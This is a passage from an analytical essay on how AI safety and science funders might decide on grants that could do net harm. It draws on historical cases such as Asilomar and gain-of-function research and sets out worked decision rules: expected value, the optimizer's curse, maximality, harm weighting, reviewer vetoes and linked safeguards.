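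| Horsepox | Any skilled laboratory with a sponsor | No public funder had a say | Misuse might come many years later |
| DEEP VZN | One government agency | Yes, the agency stopped its own programme | Misuse might come years later and be hard to trace |
| Solar geoengineering | Start-ups on a small scale, some states on a large one | Mexico could, but only on its own territory | They would see cooling but might not know what caused a drought |
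| Mirror life | Nobody yet | American agencies can refuse federal money | Probably, but perhaps too late to stop it |

The number of possible funders mattered less than whether the people able to act wanted the approval of those urging restraint. The pause on recombinant DNA research held even though the work had many possible funders. Berg's colleagues read the same journals as he did and applied to the same agency. The horsepox synthesis needed only one sponsor, Tonix, which answered to its shareholders.

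Public refusal worked best before anyone had done the experiment. Once Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished, the government could argue only about who would read the results. Refusal also worked better when one body controlled most of the money, but that body could also impose its mistakes on a whole field, as the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest.

No field could rely on learning from the damage its research did. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and experts still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. A foundation therefore has little hope of learning from experience which of its grants made a smaller disaster more likely.

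### What AI safety writers took from this

Writers on AI risk have paid most attention to Asilomar. Katja Grace studied the conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to find out whether scientists had really spotted a new danger and reduced it, as people often claim, and what AI researchers could learn from them (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Her report, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), compared the biologists' situation with preparations for AI, including how new the danger seemed in each case.

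The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which private actors limited a dangerous technology with little help from government. Such cases were rare, but it identified six that somewhat resembled AI development. Self-governance seemed more likely when the danger was easy to see, the field was small, respected scientists and journals supported restraint, and the government looked ready to step in.

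Molecular biology in 1974 met most of those conditions. In another of the six cases, one laboratory's refusal was enough to make such an effort fail. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret so that Germany could not use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published, and others soon followed.

AI researchers have tried to repeat Asilomar more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference there in 2017, where attendees agreed on principles for AI. In an open letter in March 2023, the institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, compared with 11 for Berg's letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

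The difference lies mostly in who funds the work. In 1974 a laboratory that ignored its colleagues' call for a pause risked its reputation and its next public grant. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a foundation can't stop one from training a larger model by refusing to fund it. Pausing also mostly set Berg's colleagues back a few months, whereas an AI company would lose sales and perhaps its lead over competitors.

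*Existential Risk and Science Governance* argues that people too often see only two choices for governing science, strict outside regulation or no interference, and overlook the culture and habits of researchers. Foundations can influence those habits through the people they train and the institutions they support. But this influence is slow, and once researchers join a company, its commercial plans may matter more than what they learned as students.

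The comparison works better for projects that AI safety funders pay for themselves. A foundation that supports tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen faces much the same choice as NIH did with bird flu, and before the work begins it can ask what the grantee will publish. It can also copy the way NIH enforced the Asilomar rules, which was to make an institution's funding depend on safe conduct in all its recombinant DNA research, including work NIH had not paid for. Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's money that many grantees would have to accept a similar condition, but an AI company could refuse it and raise the money from investors.

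## Decision rules for grants that may do net harm

A funder who can attach safety conditions to a grant must still decide whether to make it. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good, a small chance, p, of doing 700 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 6 − 700p. After reading everything available, the funder can say only that p lies between 0.5% and 2%.

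| Chance of disaster | Expected value of the grant |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | +2.5 |
| 0.86% | 0 |
| 1% | −1 |
| 1.25% | −2.75 |
| 2% | −8 |

### Acting on a best guess

To use plain expected value, the funder has to choose a single value for p. At the midpoint of the range, 1.25%, the grant is worth −2.75 and the funder would refuse it. Someone who thinks in ratios might choose 1%, which is double the lowest figure and half the highest, and would also refuse. But a programme officer who knows the applicant and settles on 0.7% would value the grant at +1.1 and make it.

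A disaster rate of 1% means three more disasters per thousand grants than a rate of 0.7%, and no AI safety funder has a record long enough to detect that difference. If the true rate had to be either 0.5% or 2%, a funder would need to be at least 76% sure it was 0.5% before making the grant.

Open Philanthropy used a version of this rule for its AI governance grants, where Muehlhauser met sign uncertainty more often than in technical research. The foundation required a minimum return per dollar, so a grant had to do more than break even. If the money for the risky project could do 3 units of good elsewhere, the funder should refuse even at 0.5%. To keep the rules comparable, we can assume the money would otherwise sit idle, so refusing is worth zero.

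### Correcting for the best-looking estimates

Funders choose the proposals with the highest estimated value, and those estimates are often high partly because of error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates were unbiased before selection. This can happen to a single funder comparing many projects, unlike the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many funders judge the same project.

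*Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration from Smith and Winkler's paper in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment from choosing that option. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options' true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed with new figures in a correction to their paper.

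Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a judgment about how good such options usually are, and to rank the options by the result. Suppose the true values of proposals average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative project has an estimate of +2.5 with a typical error of 3, and a familiar project has an estimate of +1 with a typical error of 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the speculative estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, and falls to +0.25. The familiar one gets a weight of 80% and falls to +0.8, so the familiar project is now the better choice.

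In the 700-unit example, this correction may not change the decision. A funder who believes that p is 0.5% and that similar proposals are worth zero on average will lower the estimate from +2.5, but never below zero. The decision changes only if the funder thinks similar proposals do harm on average. If their average value is −3 and the funder gives it the same weight as the estimate, the grant is worth −0.25.

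Nobody has a list of risky AI safety grants with known results to calculate that average from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a statistical paper on the same problem in experiments, warns that such corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when someone has already selected the best results. The correction is therefore more useful for ranking proposals than for deciding whether a proposal does net harm.

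### Keeping the whole range

A funder can also refuse to choose a single probability. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that a precise probability can understate our ignorance. Philosophers use the word cluelessness for the difficulty of telling whether an action's consequences, including those far in the future, will be good or bad overall. Mogensen retells a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who was said to have rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

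Ordinary charity has the same difficulty, though less dramatically. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, or it may reduce it by leading parents to have fewer children. Either change could be good or bad. Mogensen follows the philosopher Hilary Greaves in suggesting that someone with such conflicting evidence might reasonably hold a set of probabilities rather than a single one. *A note against the maximality rule* gives an example from AI, in which a person's probabilities that a pause in development would reduce existential risk range from 45% to 65%. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the expected value of a pause ranges from −10% to +30% of that amount.

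Under one cautious rule, the funder judges each option by the lowest expected value in its range. The risky grant's lowest expected value is −8 and refusing is worth zero, so the funder refuses. The funder would make the grant only if the highest credible figure for p were below 0.86%.

This rule can also favour making a grant. Suppose the project would remove a separate danger that, without the grant, has up to a 2% chance of causing a loss of 700 units. Refusing could then have an expected value as low as −14, so under this rule the funder should make the grant.

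The rule's main weakness is that it treats 2% as the right answer and ignores all the evidence for a lower figure. Mogensen thinks rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The rule can also lead people to pay to avoid free information, because new evidence sometimes widens the range and makes the worst case look worse.

A more permissive rule, which philosophers call maximality, forbids an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The risky grant is better than refusing at 0.5% and worse at 2%, so the funder may make the grant or refuse it. The rule would forbid the grant only if the lowest credible probability were above 0.86%.

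Maximality is attractive because it doesn't require a preference that the evidence can't support. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends the underlying idea that there may be no reason to weigh conflicting considerations one way instead of another. But the verdict can depend on where the funder draws the edge of the range. If the funder had put the lower edge at 0.9% instead of 0.5%, the rule would have forbidden the grant. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities.

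Maximality can also permit compromises that are not the best choice at any probability. Suppose the funder could pay for half the project, with half the benefit and half the risk, at the cost of 0.1 units in lost efficiency. The full grant is better than the half grant if p is low, and refusing is better if p is high, so the half grant is never the best choice. Maximality still permits it because neither alternative beats it at every probability. A stricter version, the liberal rule, would exclude it by allowing only options that are best at one or more probabilities. If the only options are the full grant and refusal, the liberal rule gives the funder no more guidance than maximality does.

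Mogensen discusses another problem, from the philosopher Adam Elga, that also applies to grants. Suppose one grant does 15 units of good if faster AI progress is harmful and 10 units of harm if it is beneficial. A second grant does 10 units of harm if faster progress is harmful and 15 units of good if it is beneficial. Making both grants guarantees a gain of 5. But if a funder can only narrow the chance that faster progress is harmful to between 20% and 90%, and considers the grants separately, maximality permits the funder to refuse both and give up that certain gain.

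Maximality permits more than most funders would like. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Mogensen argues that a donor who follows maximality need not prefer the malaria charity, because even a tiny effect on the risk of human extinction could outweigh the lives saved, and nobody knows whether that effect would raise or lower the risk. He raises similar doubts about projects meant to reduce extinction risk, since there is little good evidence that they work.

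### Giving harm extra weight

Some funders may count a unit of harm as worse than a unit of lost benefit. If the funder counts harm double, the risky grant breaks even at p = 0.43%. That is below the whole range for p, so the funder refuses without having to settle on a value. Any factor above about 1.7 has the same result. However, the evidence doesn't determine which factor to use, and a funder who wants to refuse can always choose a larger one.

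The decision can also depend on whether a funder gives extra weight to harm it causes itself. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between wanting to avoid bad outcomes for the world and wanting to avoid risk in one's own contribution. Suppose a project would prevent a 700-unit disaster that has a 1.5% chance of happening, but would have a separate 1% chance of causing another just as large. The world would gain 3.5 units on average. A funder that gives double weight to harm it causes would compare an expected benefit of 10.5 with a weighted expected harm of 14, and would refuse the grant.

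Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that such preferences can conflict with wanting the world to be better. The table gives the total good in the world. Option B includes a bonus, set here at 1 unit.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world would have either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, without a donor's grant. Option A always adds 10 units, while option B adds 21 if the world would otherwise have 0 and nothing if it would have 10. A donor who strongly dislikes risk in their own contribution will choose A. But the world ends up with an even chance of 10 or 20 units under A, and of 10 or 21 under B. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any given level of good, and more likely to reach 21.

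Donors who share this preference can also do worse as a group. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they save four lives and do no harm. But each looks only at his own risk and prefers the safe project. Two safe projects also save four lives, but they do some harm.

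*Better difference-making views* proposes versions of this preference that avoid the problems. One version sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, option A gives 10 and 20, and option B gives 10 and 21. B now adds at least as much as A in each position, so even a cautious donor will choose it.

Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is always wrong to care about one's own part in a harm, and many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But Greaves has told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to be confident of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing the outcome. AI safety funders have accepted that their grants will probably change nothing, so it would be odd for them to insist on certainty only about avoiding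 harm.

Funders may also confuse harm to the world with harm to themselves. In *Closing the LTFF*, a manager wrote that many of the grants the Long-Term Future Fund had been most excited about created the most legal risk for its parent charity. Over time, the manager began to limit what they would consider. A charity has good reason to avoid lawsuits, but those grants were not necessarily more dangerous to anyone else.

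### Buying information before the full grant

Suppose p is either 0.5% or 2%, and the funder thinks each equally likely. Funding the whole project at once has an expected value of −2.75 units. If a preliminary study could show which figure is right, the funder would go ahead only at 0.5% and would gain 2.5 units half the time, so the study is worth up to 1.25 units.

A study that is right 80% of the time is worth only 0.2 units, because correct approvals would add 1 unit on average and mistaken ones would subtract 0.8. A study that is right less than 76% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder should refuse the grant whatever the result.

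Staging fails when the first stage can do the damage itself. If the study had its own 0.18% chance of causing the 700-unit disaster, the expected loss would cancel the whole value of a perfect answer. A funder could safely pay someone to review published research on a dangerous virus, but not to make the virus to find out how dangerous it is.

Even a small grant to start an organisation can be hard to reverse. In replies to *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who then led the fund, explained that it had a higher bar for organisations than for other projects. An organisation may carry on after the fund has decided it isn't worth supporting. A weak group that works with politicians can also "take up the space", so better groups stay away or feel they have to work through it. The fund set a much higher bar for grants that involved contact with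 policymakers than for policy research.

The applicant who wrote the criticism replied that refusing a grant can increase risk too. A new group may make more mistakes if it can't afford an experienced communications person. Paying for that person early could reduce the danger the funder is worried about.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used another kind of first stage, in which an application normally needed a small speculation grant from one person before it could enter the main round. *Lightcone Commons*, which announces a platform with a similar process, says the platform's organisers intend to drop that requirement. A speculation grant shows that somebody likes a project, but it gives the funder little information about p unless it pays for work that could reveal a danger.

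### Letting any reviewer refuse

A veto works much like the cautious rule for ranges, except that the reviewers' estimates set the range. Suppose three reviewers independently estimate p, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5% and 2%. One reviewer alone would approve the grant 24% of the time. All three would approve it only 1.3% of the time, because the highest of their estimates averages about 1.6%.

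That may be what a funder wants when a mistake could lose 700 units. But if reviewers can veto anything for any reason, they will also block projects whose worst outcome is wasted money. The applicant who criticised the Long-Term Future Fund saw this danger in its use of outside experts. If each expert objects to different policy projects, the fund's standard becomes stricter than any one expert's, and almost nothing may pass. Some applicants reported that an anonymous person had vetoed their grant and that the fund couldn't tell them who or why.

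The managers replied that they rarely consulted more than one or two experts. One conceded that the fund probably wouldn't make a policy or biosecurity grant if the expert it asked was negative, and that it might ask more people about policy than about other subjects. Within the fund, however, one manager's excitement was generally enough for a grant to be made, and any colleague who wanted to block it was expected to have a strong reason.

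A veto is easier to defend if it covers only harms the funder has named in advance. The reviewer should also have to estimate p. A reviewer who puts p at 0.6% has no expected-value reason to block the grant, however worrying the project sounds.

### Pairing a risky grant with a safer one

An unrelated good grant never makes a grant with negative expected value worthwhile, because the funder could make the good grant alone. If p is 2%, the risky grant has an expected value of −8 units, so adding a project worth 8 units would bring the expected total to zero. Funding only the second project would keep all 8 units.

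Pairing makes more sense if the second grant reduces the danger of the first. The second grant could fund a safeguard such as an independent security team, or a specialist who decides what the researchers may publish. If the safeguard cuts p by 57% or more, the risky grant breaks even or does better across the whole range. If the safeguard costs the equivalent of 1 unit, it has to cut p by about 64% to achieve this.

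The funder has to be sure the safeguard will be in place before the danger arises, and that the two grants don't depend on the same mistaken assumption. For example, a security team offers little protection if it has misunderstood how the method could leak. The funder should also make the risky grant conditional on the safeguard, since an applicant might otherwise take the money and neglect the precautions.

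A funder could also offset risk by supporting projects that would succeed in opposite circumstances, as in Elga's pair of bets. If each grant can gain 15 units or lose 10, making both guarantees a gain of 5. If each can gain 10 or lose 15, making both guarantees a loss of 5. Funding campaigns for and against the same law would probably produce a loss, because the campaigns mostly cancel each other out and both cost money.

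### Rules for a small staff and for a group of funders

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* counted 878 applications. Four hours of risk analysis on each would have taken one person nearly two years. Bergal wrote that a quantified analysis of every application would be nice, but that the fund had limited time and should concentrate on projects with an unusually large upside.

That priority saves time, but it can miss a mediocre project that could do great damage. A commenter who knew how at least three similar funders worked said those funders mostly judged risk by overall impression and almost never considered the risk of refusing a grant. A quick initial screen for serious, lasting harm would take much less time than a full analysis. If one application in 20 needed the full four hours, the work would take about four and a half weeks.

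For those applications, staff can first calculate the break-even chance of harm by dividing the expected benefit by the possible harm. In the example it is 6/700, or 0.86%. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the real chance is clearly below that figure, clearly above it or too uncertain to tell. This is much easier than defending an exact estimate, though it still requires a rough idea of how large the harm could be.

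| Rule | Result in the example | Use by a small staff | Use by several funders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Refuse at 1%, fund at 0.7% | Easy | Possible if they pool their estimates |
| Correction for high estimates | Depends on how good similar grants usually are | Easy as a rough discount | They could combine their records to improve it |
| Judge by the worst figure | Refuse | Easy once staff agree on a range | Possible if they agree on the highest credible figure |
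| Forbid only what is worse on every figure | Fund or refuse | Easy, but often gives no answer | Unsuitable, because one funder can go ahead |
| Count harm double | Refuse | Easy | Hard, because they may want different factors |
| Study first | Worth doing if the study is safe, cheap and accurate enough | Practical for a few grants | Works if nobody pays for the next stage early |
| Veto for each of three reviewers | Almost always refuse | Easy | Best limited to harms they have named in advance |
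| Linked safeguard | Fund if it cuts the chance by at least 57% | Needs specialist advice | They could all require the same safeguard |

Maximality is especially risky for a group. If maximality permits each of five funders to fund or refuse a grant, and each in effect tosses a coin, there is a 97% chance that at least one will fund it. The group would need a further rule for grants with no clear answer, such as the raised thresholds or majority votes that Bostrom and colleagues discuss.

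Studies and safeguards are easier for funders to adopt jointly, because funders need to agree only on what the applicant must do before anyone pays for the dangerous part, not on p. An applicant then gains nothing by looking for a less careful funder within the group, although a funder outside it could still pay.

*Lightcone Commons* describes a process that several funders already share. Funders and evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This prevents two donors from paying for the same thing twice, but an enthusiastic donor still doesn't learn how dangerous the others think a project is. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money directed through them, so an evaluator who talks donors out of a dangerous $500,000 grant loses $10,000 unless the money goes to another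 project they recommended.

The participants could add a question for projects that might do serious harm, asking each funder to estimate p before seeing the others' answers. Suppose three funders answer 0.6%, 0.7% and 1.8%. The example grant is worth +1.1 at the middle figure and −6.6 at the highest. Before choosing between those figures, the group should ask the third funder what the others have missed.
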